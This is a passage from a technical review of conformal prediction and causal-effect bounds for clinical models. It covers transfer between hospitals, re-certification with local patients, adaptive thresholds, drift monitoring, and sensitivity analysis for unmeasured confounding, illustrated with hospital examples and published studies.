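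*Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2024) uses the data to set how much weight each source gets. Liu and colleagues predicted how long children would stay in hospital after the Norwood procedure, a high-risk operation for heart defects. Of 3,457 operations in the United States, 752 had no recorded length of stay. Liu and colleagues treated each of four regions in turn as the target and calculated one threshold from its own patients and one from each of the other regions. They then averaged the thresholds, giving less weight to regions whose thresholds differed from the target's.

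Borrowing could make the intervals much shorter. For one child in the South, the 80% interval was over 30 days shorter than the one based on Southern patients alone. For a child in the Midwest, the 50% interval ran from 24 to 40 days. But Liu and colleagues reported these widths for only four randomly chosen children, and they measured coverage only in simulations because the missing lengths of stay were unknown.

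The method also does not solve hospital B's problem, because it needs recorded outcomes from the target region to determine which other regions to rely on. It also assumes that children with missing outcomes resemble children with the same characteristics whose outcomes were recorded. Simply pooling all regions gave similar intervals, which may mean that the regions differed little. Each region also combines many hospitals, so the study provides little evidence about any single hospital.

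### Treating hospitals as the sampled units

The remaining approach assumes that B is exchangeable with K earlier hospitals, for example because all of them are random draws from the same population of hospitals. It makes no assumption about how B differs from any particular hospital. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) and *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) study this setting.

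Suppose a model was trained elsewhere, and each of K hospitals has enough outcomes to calculate the threshold it needed for 90% coverage. B's threshold is unknown, but by the ranking argument it is equally likely to be in any of the K+1 positions. It is the highest with probability 1/(K+1), so the largest threshold from the K hospitals is enough for B with probability at least K/(K+1). Raising that probability to 90% requires nine hospitals.

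With exactly nine hospitals, B must use the highest threshold, so one hospital with poor records can make the sets large everywhere. With 19 hospitals, B can use the second highest threshold, and with 99 it can ignore the highest nine. More patients at the same hospitals make each threshold more accurate but do not raise K, the number of hospitals. The pooled experiment by You and colleagues calibrated on about eight hospitals, and this guarantee needs at least nine.

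The 90% is the probability that B is a hospital where the threshold works. In the other 10% of cases, coverage at B can be arbitrarily low, so the guarantee for a random patient at a random new hospital is only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The earlier risk control rule can guarantee 90% for that patient if each hospital's miss rate replaces a patient's loss. With nine hospitals, the rule allows no misses. With 19, it allows an average miss rate of up to 5.3%, and with 99, up to 9.1%.

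None of these figures is a guarantee for hospital B in particular. The 90% is an average over hospitals, and it doesn't account for what B's managers may know about it, such as that it treats mostly children or has half the usual number of nurses. Marginal coverage has the same limitation for individual patients, but here a failure affects everyone the hospital treats. Exchangeability is also doubtful if the earlier hospitals volunteered for research or if their records are ten years old.

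Hospital B can get a better guarantee once it has some outcomes from its own patients. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines data from earlier groups with a few observed outcomes from the new group. Re-certification resets the threshold using only local outcomes.

### Assumptions and costs compared

The table assumes a 90% coverage target at hospital B.

| Method | Assumption | Can B check it without outcomes? | Cost |
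|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio weights | Similar patients have the same chance of each outcome, and A has treated every kind of patient B admits | Overlap can be checked, outcome chances cannot | Very large sets if the hospitals' patients differ |
| Label-shift weights | Patients with the same outcome look alike at both hospitals | Partly, from the distribution of predicted risks | Guarantee only approximate with estimated weights |
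| Separate threshold for each outcome | Same as for label-shift weights | Partly | Larger sets, and at least nine calibration patients with each outcome |
| Worst case with Γ = 5 | No combination of characteristics and outcome is more than five times as common at B | Only for characteristics | 98% target at A and at least 49 calibration patients |
| Divergence or total variation limit | The overall shift stays below a chosen size | Only for characteristics | Stricter target at A |
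| Highest threshold among known hospitals | B's patients are a mixture of theirs | Only for characteristics | The most difficult hospital sets the size of the sets |
| Multi-source average | At the target, missing outcomes resemble recorded ones for similar patients | No | Needs some outcomes from the target |
| Hospitals as sampled units | B is exchangeable with the earlier hospitals | Only by comparing known features of the hospitals | At least nine hospitals with outcomes, and no promise about B in particular |

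## How many local patients does it take to restore the guarantee, and how long does it last?

Once hospital B has outcomes for some of its own patients, it no longer needs to assume anything about how it differs from hospital A. It can keep A's model and use these outcomes to reset the threshold, a step known as re-certification. The proofs require B's calibration patients and new patients to be exchangeable, wherever the model came from. The guarantee therefore applies again at B for as long as B's patients and care stay the same. Re-certification does not improve the model, so the new prediction sets may be large.

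### Re-certifying a program that outlines organs

Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, measured how many local patients it takes to restore the guarantee for a program that outlines 12 abdominal organs on CT scans. They trained the program on the public AMOS collection and then applied it to RAOS, a set of 163 clinical scans, 96 of them from patients who had lost all or part of an organ to surgery. Each organ has its own threshold, which should keep the average loss (the share of the organ's volume that the program misses) at or below 10%.

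On other AMOS scans, every organ met the limit in at least 95% of random splits. On RAOS, seven of the 12 organs exceeded it. The missed share of the duodenum rose from 6% to 30% and that of the right kidney from 6% to 14%. The spleen was just over the limit at 10.5%. Surgery doesn't seem to be the cause, because the average loss was about 11% in ordinary cancer patients and 12% in patients with an organ fully removed.

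Two of the five organs that stayed within the limit were the adrenal glands, and their thresholds were zero. At that threshold, the program marked the whole scan as adrenal gland, so it could not miss any adrenal tissue. Adhikary and colleagues call such a threshold vacuous.

Vacuous thresholds can make a transfer look safer than it is. When Adhikary and colleagues calibrated on 59 AMOS scans instead of all 236, the number of organs over the limit on RAOS typically fell from seven to two, because a smaller sample requires more cautious thresholds. With a 5% limit, the number fell from six to none, but eight of the 12 thresholds were vacuous.

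Adhikary and colleagues therefore counted a re-certified threshold as usable only if it kept the loss within the limit on other RAOS scans and at least half of the marked volume belonged to the organ. Six organs passed with 25 local scans under the best high-probability bound: the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys. The table shows how many scans each needed under three rules. The first two guarantee the limit for at least 90% of calibration samples, while the third, conformal risk control, guarantees it only on average over samples.

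| Rule | Scans for a 10% limit | Scans for a 5% limit | Scans for a 10% limit on all organs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound | 25 | 50–80 | 50–60 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | 30–40 | 60–100, never for the right kidney | 60–100 |
| Conformal risk control | 10–15 | 25 | Not studied |

The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound works like a series of bets that the average loss is below 10%. The stake grows when the program misses less than 10% of the organ on a scan and shrinks when it misses more. If the true average were above 10%, the chance of the stake ever growing tenfold would be at most 10%, so a threshold passes once the stake has grown that much. When losses vary little between scans, the bets can be larger and the stake grows faster. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound ignores this variation. With 25 scans, it led the program to mark surrounding healthy tissue totalling 21 times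 the liver's volume, compared with 0.16 times under the betting bound.

Conformal risk control needed the fewest scans, but some of its results were very poor. With 25 local scans, the average loss was within the limit, but the program missed more than 10% of one organ in 17.4% of cases. In the worst cases, it missed almost the entire gallbladder or right kidney. Under the betting bound, it missed more than 10% in at most 1.0% of cases for any organ.

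This comparison makes the betting bound look slightly better than it is. The betting bound's figures cover six organs, while those for conformal risk control cover nine, including harder ones. The betting bound's thresholds were also far more cautious than the target required, with an average loss of at most 1.2%. A hospital could probably get fewer bad cases from conformal risk control too by choosing a lower limit.

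The guarantee was much harder to restore for the other six organs. Under the betting bound, the pancreas needed about 40 scans and the oesophagus about 80. The gallbladder, duodenum and adrenal glands never reached a usable threshold with up to 100 scans.

Guaranteeing all 12 organs at once takes more scans. If each organ's guarantee may fail for 10% of calibration samples, the theorem still allows at least one of the 12 to fail in every sample. To be 90% confident in all of them together, the hospital can allow each organ a 0.83% chance of failure (10%/12). Even if the program missed nothing in the calibration scans, this would raise the minimum from 22 scans to 46 for a 10% limit, and from 45 to 94 for a 5% limit. With the 5% limit and up to 100 scans, the betting bound produced a usable threshold only for the liver, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound didn't produce one for any organ.

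These numbers come from one program and one local site. The guarantee also covers only organs that are present, so it places no limit on how often the program outlines a kidney that a surgeon has removed.

### When re-certification changes little, and when it restores only the average

Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, found almost no benefit from resetting the threshold. Their model's accuracy fell from about 99% to 94% on blood cell images from an outside collection. They reset the threshold on 1,000 of these images and tested it on 1,000 others. The new threshold gave coverage of 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. The old threshold gave 94.1%, 89.8% and 79.7% on all 2,000 images, less than one percentage point lower at each target. A hospital would still need labelled local images to check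 whether its old threshold was good enough.

After re-certification, coverage at all three targets exactly equals the share of images with a non-empty prediction set, which means every non-empty set contained the correct label. That would be surprising for a model that misclassified 6% of the images, so the coverage calculation may contain an error. The outside images also came only from healthy people, so the new threshold provides no guarantee for the leukaemia cells the model must also recognise.

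Re-certification made more difference in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026), which tested a program that shows a reviewer where the outline of a skin lesion may be wrong. The program should miss at most 20% of errors on average, both near the outline and far from it. With its original thresholds, it missed 26% of the distant errors in an outside set of 200 images. Paul and colleagues then recalibrated it on a random 100 of these images and tested it on the other 100, repeating this 100 times. The average miss rate for distant errors fell to 19.3%, but it was still above 20% in 41% of the splits.

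Some of those 41% reflect chance in the test images, and an expectation guarantee permits all 41%. Paul and colleagues point out that only images with a distant error can help to set the threshold for distant errors, so the number of those images matters, not the total. A typical sample of 100 contained 59 of them.

### Rare outcomes and small hospitals

The problem is much worse for a model that predicts death. A hospital with 5% mortality needs 500 admissions on average to collect 25 deaths for setting a separate "dies" threshold, and about 670 to be 95% sure of collecting them. Sepsis can be even rarer. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports sepsis in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital stays, or 3.3%. At that rate, collecting 25 cases would take about 760 stays on average.

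Twenty-five deaths are also less informative than 25 liver scans. The missed share of a liver is usually small and varies little, whereas a prediction set either includes a death or misses it. For a 10% limit with 90% confidence, the hospital may not miss any of the 25 deaths, and it would need 38 deaths before it could miss one. The threshold must therefore be the lowest predicted risk among the 25 patients who died, and every future patient at or above it gets a set that includes "dies". If the model predicted a very low risk for one of those 25, almost everyone will get the set "survives or dies". The weaker expectation guarantee allows one miss among the 25 deaths.

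An intensive care unit with 300 admissions a year and 5% mortality has 15 deaths a year, so it would need 20 months to collect 25 deaths and two and a half years to collect 38. The longer it collects data, the more likely it is to change its treatments or begin admitting different patients, and its oldest calibration patients may then no longer be exchangeable with its newest.

### Adjusting the threshold after every patient

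Re-certification doesn't come with an expiry date, because the theorem assumes that nothing changes and cannot predict when something will. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjusts the method's caution after each outcome. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the miss rate that the method uses to set the threshold for patient t. Then

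αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. Each correct set raises αₜ by 0.001, so nine correct sets cancel one miss.

The method has a guarantee that requires no assumption about the patients at all. If αₜ falls below 0, the next set includes every outcome and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up the updates over T patients shows that the average miss rate differs from α by exactly (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), with t = T, and therefore

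|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ) / (γT).

If αₜ starts at 0.10, this bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 0.91 points after 10,000. A unit that sees 1,000 patients a year would need ten years to reach the lower figure.

The 9.1-point bound is wide mainly because it also covers the case of too few misses. αₜ starts at 0.10 and can't go below −0.01, so the number of misses can never exceed 10% of patients by more than 0.11/0.01 = 11. After 1,000 patients the miss rate is therefore at most 11.1%, well below the 19.1% that the two-sided bound allows.

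However, the guarantee is an average over all patients since the first, so it need not hold in any given week. Suppose the model has done well for months and αₜ has risen to 0.30. If treatment then changes, the method could miss 34 patients in a row before its sets include every outcome. In a unit with 1,000 patients a year, that is nearly two weeks of admissions. The method compensates by giving later patients larger sets, which does not help the patients it missed.

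A larger step size speeds up the response but makes the prediction sets erratic. With γ = 0.1, the two-sided bound after 1,000 patients is only 1 percentage point, but two misses in a row would take αₜ from 0.10 to −0.08, and the sets for at least the next eight patients would include every possible outcome. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the same trade-off between slow adaptation and unstable coverage.

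Gibbs and Candès also bound the error at individual time steps, but only under further assumptions about how the data change. Their later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), acknowledges that none of the three main assumptions can reasonably be expected to hold in practice, and it introduces a method that adapts to the size of the shift instead of relying on them.

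### Outcomes that arrive late

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Average coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90% with their method but strayed far from 90% with a fixed level. However, each day's stock price is known before the next day's prediction, whereas a hospital may admit dozens of patients before it learns the first one's outcome.

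*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) extends the guarantee to outcomes that arrive late. If each outcome arrives τ patients later, the updates split into τ separate sequences. With τ = 5, patient 1's outcome affects the prediction set for patient 6, then patient 11, and so on. Each sequence has its own errors to correct, so the bound is τ times as large.

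If hospital A uses death within 30 days as the outcome and admits 1,000 patients a year, τ is about 82. The two-sided bound is 75 percentage points after ten years. The limit on excess misses rises from 11 to 902, so the miss rate over those ten years could reach 19%. The hospital can't avoid the delay by using outcomes as soon as they arrive, because patients with short stays would be overrepresented.

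These are worst cases, and El Halabi and Brandt's simulations suggest that the effect of a delay often depends on how long the changes last. If an influenza surge lasts two weeks and outcomes take four weeks to observe, the correction comes after the surge has ended and makes the prediction sets too large for ordinary patients. A lasting change in treatment would give the method time to adjust.

### How quickly can a hospital detect drift?

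A hospital can also leave the threshold alone and monitor for drift, a gradual or sudden shift over time. Monitoring the model's inputs does not require waiting for outcomes. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how the Israeli health organisation Clalit did this for a model that predicts hospital admission. In mid-2023, its system correctly detected a change in the recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood marker of tissue damage. A retrospective simulation estimated that, if left uncorrected for 18 months, the change would have had very little effect on most predictions. It would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1 point for about 1%.

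Monitoring a model's inputs cannot show how much a shift lowers coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight models for supply-chain tasks that underwent the same shift at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift for all eight, but coverage fell by anywhere from 0.1 to 77 percentage points. Adaptive conformal inference restored overall coverage but made the prediction sets much less informative.

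*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found the opposite failure in simulations, where performance fell without a reliable alarm. The share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that checked 22 input features at each step raised scattered alarms from the start, unrelated to the size of the drift. A monitor that used outcomes raised the alarm soon after performance began to fall if outcomes were available immediately, and several steps later if they took a week. With the delays of months or years that are realistic in mental health care, it raised no alarm within the simulated period.

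Some methods estimate performance from the model's own predicted risks instead of waiting for outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that these estimates are typically too optimistic under concept shift. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, and reports good results on a large internal medicine dataset. This method can also miss concept shift, because it doesn't use outcomes.

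Doctors' agreement with a model is another possible substitute for outcomes. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), two commercial programs read old chest X-rays at two NHS trusts to simulate routine use. The programs' outputs were mostly stable at the one trust with usable data. Staff agreement with the programs was stable at one trust but rose over three months at the other, which Luis and colleagues interpret as possible automation bias. If staff start to defer to a program, agreement can rise even while the program gets worse.

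Monitoring performance directly can require many patients. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor, which adds up deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The monitor tracked a fairness gap between patients with commercial insurance and those who had Medicaid or no insurance. At one setting, it detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts after an average of about 3,000 patients, or three years of admissions at hospital A. That average excludes the eight shifts it missed. It also raised 27 false alarms at that setting.

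A large fall in overall coverage should show up sooner. If hospital A checks 100 outcomes and raises the alarm at 16 or more misses, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm at 90% coverage and an 87% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. But the same test for coverage among patients who die needs 100 deaths, or about 2,000 admissions. To re-certify, the hospital would then need another 25 to 38 deaths from after the change, or 500 to 760 more admissions. At 1,000 admissions a year, detecting the problem and setting a new threshold could take more than two and a half years, assuming nothing else changes in the meantime and treatment prompted by the model has not altered the outcomes.

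## What can be guaranteed about the effect of a treatment decision?

Re-certification and monitoring concern how well a model predicts patients' outcomes, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether the treatment would change the outcome. Suppose a model correctly estimates that two patients each have a 30% risk of death under usual care. A drug might cut one patient's risk to 10% and leave the other's unchanged. Calibration and coverage compare predictions with outcomes under usual care, so good calibration and 90% coverage can't show which patient the drug would help.

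Statisticians define a treatment's effect using potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a patient would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome the same patient would have without it. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect on mortality is the death rate if everyone were treated minus the death rate if nobody were. A hospital sees only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so every statement about effects depends on how the unseen outcome is inferred.

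### Bounds that assume nothing

Hospital A has records of 1,000 patients with sepsis. Doctors gave 400 of them a drug, and 80 of these patients died (20%). Of the 600 who did not get the drug, 60 died (10%). The 10-point difference is the drug's effect only if the two groups would have died at the same rate without the drug. If doctors gave it to the sickest patients, the drug could be harmless or even helpful.

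Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) takes the most cautious approach and allows the missing outcomes to be anything. If all 1,000 patients had received the drug, the 80 deaths among the treated would still have happened, and between 0 and 600 of the other 600 patients could have died, so mortality would be between 8% and 68%. If nobody had received it, the 60 deaths among the untreated would still have happened, and between 0 and 400 of the other 400 patients could have died, so mortality would be between 6% and 46%. The drug's effect on mortality could therefore be anywhere from 8 − 46 = −38 to 68 − 6 = +62 percentage points.

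This range is always 100 points wide because each patient has one missing outcome. The 600 untreated patients account for 60 points and the 400 treated patients for 40. Records from a million patients would give a range just as wide. The range also always includes zero, since any set of records could have come from a treatment that makes no difference to anyone.

The records narrow the range, which would be −100 to +100 without them. Hospital A can be certain that the drug would not have saved half of these patients. But it can't tell whether the drug helps or harms, which is what its doctors want to know.

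### What an instrument adds

An instrument is something that affects which patients get treated but is otherwise unrelated to their outcomes. Suppose a senior doctor at hospital A favours the drug and is on duty every other week.

| Weeks | Patients | Given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor on duty | 500 | 350 | 70 | 15 |
| Senior doctor away | 500 | 50 | 10 | 45 |

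The no-assumption bounds can now be calculated for each row. If every patient had received the drug, mortality would be 14% to 44% in the senior doctor's weeks and 2% to 92% in the other weeks. Patients don't choose which week to fall ill, so this mortality should be the same in both rows and must therefore lie where the ranges overlap, between 14% and 44%. If nobody had received the drug, the ranges would be 3% to 73% and 9% to 19% respectively, which overlap between 9% and 19%. The drug's effect on mortality is therefore between −5 and +35 percentage points.

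The width has fallen from 100 points to 40. Those 40 points are the 30% of patients who went untreated in the senior doctor's weeks plus the 10% who were treated in the other weeks. In a randomised trial where everyone follows their assignment, both percentages are zero, so the only uncertainty left is sampling error. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived the tightest possible bounds for yes-or-no outcomes (Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*). Their formula also gives −5 to +35 here, but in other cases it can give a narrower range than the simple intersection.

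According to Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, an instrument must be associated with treatment, be independent of the potential outcomes among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and affect the outcome only through treatment. The hospital can check the first condition by counting. The last condition fails if the senior doctor also starts antibiotics sooner, because patients in those weeks would then do better partly because of the earlier antibiotics. Records can sometimes show that an instrument is bad, for example if the ranges from the two rows don't overlap, but overlapping ranges don't prove that it is good.

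Many studies add the assumption that the instrument never makes anyone less likely to be treated. This gives a single number instead of a range, but only for patients whose treatment depends on the instrument, and nobody can identify those patients individually. At hospital A, they would be the patients who get the drug only when the senior doctor is on duty.

### Limiting the influence of unrecorded factors

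Most hospitals have no convincing instrument. The usual alternative is to assume that unmeasured confounding exists but is limited. In the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, a number Λ of at least 1 sets the limit. If x is a patient's recorded data and u is everything relevant that went unrecorded, then

1/Λ ≤ (odds of treatment given x and u) / (odds of treatment given x) ≤ Λ.

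Λ = 1 means that unrecorded factors don't affect who gets treated, and Λ = 2 means that they can at most double or halve the odds of treatment. At hospital A, the odds of getting the drug are 400 to 600, a probability of 40%. If nothing else in the records helps predict who gets the drug, then under Λ = 2 a doctor's private knowledge of a patient can at most lower this probability to 25% or raise it to 57%.

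By Bayes' rule, the same factor limits how far the unobserved death rates can be from the observed ones. Of the treated patients, 20% died, so with Λ = 2, between 10% and 40% of the untreated patients would have died had they received the drug. Mortality with everyone treated is then between 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14% and 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%. Of the untreated patients, 10% died, so between 5% and 20% of the treated patients would have died without the drug. Mortality with nobody treated is then between 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8% and 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. Treating everyone instead of nobody therefore changes mortality by between 14 − 14 = 0 and 32 − 8 = +24 percentage points.

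| Λ | Mortality if all treated | Mortality if none treated | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | +10 |
| 1.5 | 16–26% | 9–12% | +4 to +17 |
| 2 | 14–32% | 8–14% | 0 to +24 |
| 3 | 12–44% | 7–18% | −6 to +37 |
| No limit | 8–68% | 6–46% | −38 to +62 |

The critical value is the value at which the range first reaches zero, here exactly 2. The drug raises mortality in these patients unless unrecorded factors can double the odds of treatment, in which case we can't tell from the records whether it does.

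*Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) proved which bounds are sharp, meaning that every effect inside them is compatible with the data and with Λ. It also showed that an influential earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya gives bounds that are too wide. For hospital A with Λ = 2, the earlier method gives about −6 to +30. It treats each patient who got the drug as standing for several patients in the whole group, but doesn't require these numbers to add up to the size of the group. At its highest estimate of mortality under treatment, the 400 treated patients stand for 880 people, although the hospital admitted 1,000. A doctor using the older bounds might wrongly conclude that even mild confounding could explain the finding.

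An instrument can also be combined with a limit on confounding. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen calculate a range of mortality rates at a given Λ for each value of the instrument, then keep only the rates that lie in both ranges. At hospital A, with Λ = 2 within each set of weeks, this leaves an effect of +6 to +16.5 points, while neither the instrument nor the limit alone excludes zero. In Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen's own invented trial, the range is −12 to +48 points with the instrument alone, −5 to +32 with Λ = 1.6 alone, and +13 to +29 with both.

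Λ limits confounding for every patient, which can be unsuitable when confounding is strong in only a few. Suppose that 50 of the 80 treated patients who died were already dying when doctors tried the drug as a last resort. Their odds of treatment were far more than double the average, so Λ = 2 excludes this case. Without these 50, the treated group has 30 deaths among 350 patients, or 8.6%, compared with 10% among the untreated. If the 50 would have died either way, the drug's average effect is −1.4 points, and strong confounding in 5% of patients has made a small benefit look like harm.

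*Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (Bonvini and Kennedy, 2019) bounds the effect of treatment by limiting the share of patients who may be confounded. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) gives exact formulas for such bounds when the outcome is yes-or-no, without limiting how strong the confounding may be within that share.

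### A catheter that appeared to raise mortality

Much of this work uses the example of right heart catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube through a vein into the heart to measure pressures there. In 1996, Alfred Connors and colleagues reported lower survival among critically ill patients who had the procedure within 24 hours. Their records cover 5,735 patients at five American hospitals, 2,184 of whom had the procedure.

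*Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (Dorn, Guo and Kallus, 2021) reanalysed these records with machine learning. Assuming no unmeasured confounding, the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 7.8). The range of possible effects reached zero at Λ = 1.23, or at Λ = 1.12 after also allowing for sampling error.

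These values are small. At Λ = 1.23, a patient with the average 38% chance of catheterisation would have a chance of between 33% and 43%. Doctors notice how a patient looks and breathes, and these impressions plausibly shift their decisions by that much. The study recorded an unusually rich set of characteristics, but the conclusion still depends on what it did not record. Dorn and colleagues think the original study's sensitivity analysis was too reassuring.

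Newer work on survival times found a similar result. Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding*, estimated the difference in survival with and without the catheter at several times over the first 50 days. Assuming no confounding, the difference was always unfavourable to the catheter, but a Λ of about 1.2 was enough to remove it at 30 days. Bonvini and Kennedy, who instead limit the proportion of patients affected by confounding, describe the finding against the catheter as robust to confounding in 5% of patients, about 290 people, and leave specialists to judge whether that is enough.

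### How large should Λ be?

Hospital A can calculate a range for any Λ, but it cannot determine the right Λ from its records. In the best-known success, the limit on Λ came from outside the data. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (Díaz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how Jerome Cornfield and colleagues defended the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1959. An unrecorded factor could explain the link only if it made people nine times as likely to smoke. Researchers looked for a genetic or hormonal factor that strong and found nothing close.

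Díaz and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Food and Drug Administration, want researchers to fix the plausible range before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose whichever limit preserves the finding. They also recommend defining the range in terms of quantities that existing science can estimate. They give the example of a long-term study of nifurtimox, a drug for Chagas disease, which lost over 90% of its untreated patients to follow-up. The conclusion that the drug works holds if fewer than 19% of treated patients would have cleared the infection without it, and estimates of that rate from other studies are about 5% or less. But no comparable literature exists on how strongly a doctor's unrecorded impressions affect the odds of catheterisation.

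A common substitute is to hide each recorded characteristic in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. Baitairian and colleagues did this with the catheter records. For each characteristic, they found the largest change in any patient's odds, which ranged from a factor of 1.07 for the least important characteristic to 35.6 for the most important, with a median of 1.63. Only eight characteristics fell below the critical value of 1.2. If the study missed one factor as influential as a typical recorded one, its conclusion could be wrong. However, nothing guarantees that an unrecorded factor resembles the recorded ones, and a maximum over thousands of patients can depend on a few unusual cases.

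Randomised trials provide firmer evidence about Λ, but only a lower bound. Suppose a trial among the same kinds of patient found that hospital A's drug lowers mortality by 6 points. The table above shows that the hospital's records are compatible with an effect of −6 only if Λ is at least 3, so confounding must be at least that strong. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a statistical test that allows for sampling error. In large samples, the test gives a lower bound on the true Λ with about 95% confidence.

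A test of the method used data on hormone replacement therapy from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial and an observational study side by side. The observational study suggested that the therapy protected against stroke and coronary heart disease, while the trial indicated the opposite. For heart disease, the lower limit on the strength of confounding, Λ, was 1.224. This was above the critical value of 1.164, so confounding was strong enough to overturn the finding. Much of the confounding came from how long women had already been taking hormones. Among women who had not used them before, the lower limit fell to 1.009, just below that group's critical value of 1.017. For stroke, the lower limit stayed above the critical value even in these women.

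The test can show that an observational study is too confounded to trust, but passing it does not prove that the study is safe to rely on. If confounding biases the estimated effect upward in some patients and downward in others, the average can still match the trial's exactly. Confounding may also be much stronger among patients whom the trial excluded, and studying those patients is often the reason for using observational data. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) addresses the averaging problem by estimating a lower limit on the largest bias in any subgroup, but the true largest bias may be greater than that limit.

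*Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (Hussain, Shih and colleagues, 2022) uses trials to choose between observational estimates, without setting Λ. Its example is carfilzomib for multiple myeloma. A 2015 trial covered patients who had relapsed, but no trial covered newly diagnosed patients until 2020. An observational dataset included both groups, but different analyses of it reached opposing conclusions about newly diagnosed patients. The method discards any analysis that disagrees with the trial about relapsed patients by more than chance would plausibly explain. It then reports an interval for newly diagnosed patients that contains the confidence intervals of all the remaining analyses.

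In large samples, this interval has its stated coverage if at least one of the original analyses is right about both groups. This is a much weaker assumption than that all of them are right, but the trial cannot confirm it, because an analysis can match the trial in relapsed patients and still be confounded in newly diagnosed ones.

### Intervals for one patient's effect

All of these ranges concern average effects. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 20% of patients die with a drug and 20% die without it. The drug may make no difference to whether any patient dies, or it may save 20% of patients and kill another 20%. Even a very large trial can't distinguish these cases, because researchers can observe each patient's outcome either with the drug or without it, but not both.

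*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around a treatment's effect on an individual patient. Suppose a patient who did not receive a drug stayed in hospital for 12 days. To find a range for the stay with the drug, the method calibrates on patients who received it. Those patients may be older or sicker, so the method reweights them to resemble the untreated ones, as in the covariate-shift correction described earlier. If the resulting 90% interval is 5 to 11 days, then the 90% interval for the drug's effect is a reduction of 1 to 7 days.

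For a new patient, neither the outcome with treatment nor the outcome without it has been observed. A simple method is to build a 95% interval for each outcome and subtract one interval from the other. If the hospital stay would be 4 to 12 days with the drug and 7 to 16 days without it, the drug's effect is between −12 and +5 days. Each interval misses the true outcome at most 5% of the time, so the combined interval misses the true effect at most 10% of the time. The combined interval is wide because it allows for the best case under one option occurring together with the worst case under the other.

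In a randomised trial where patients follow their assignment, the researchers know the probability of treatment, so the weights are exact and the coverage guarantee holds for any sample size. In ordinary records, coverage is only approximate, and it requires both a good estimate of either the treatment probabilities or the outcome distribution and the absence of unmeasured confounding. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) concludes that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is often hard to justify. *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework* (2025) addresses the harder case of a series of treatment decisions, which is closer to how intensive care works.

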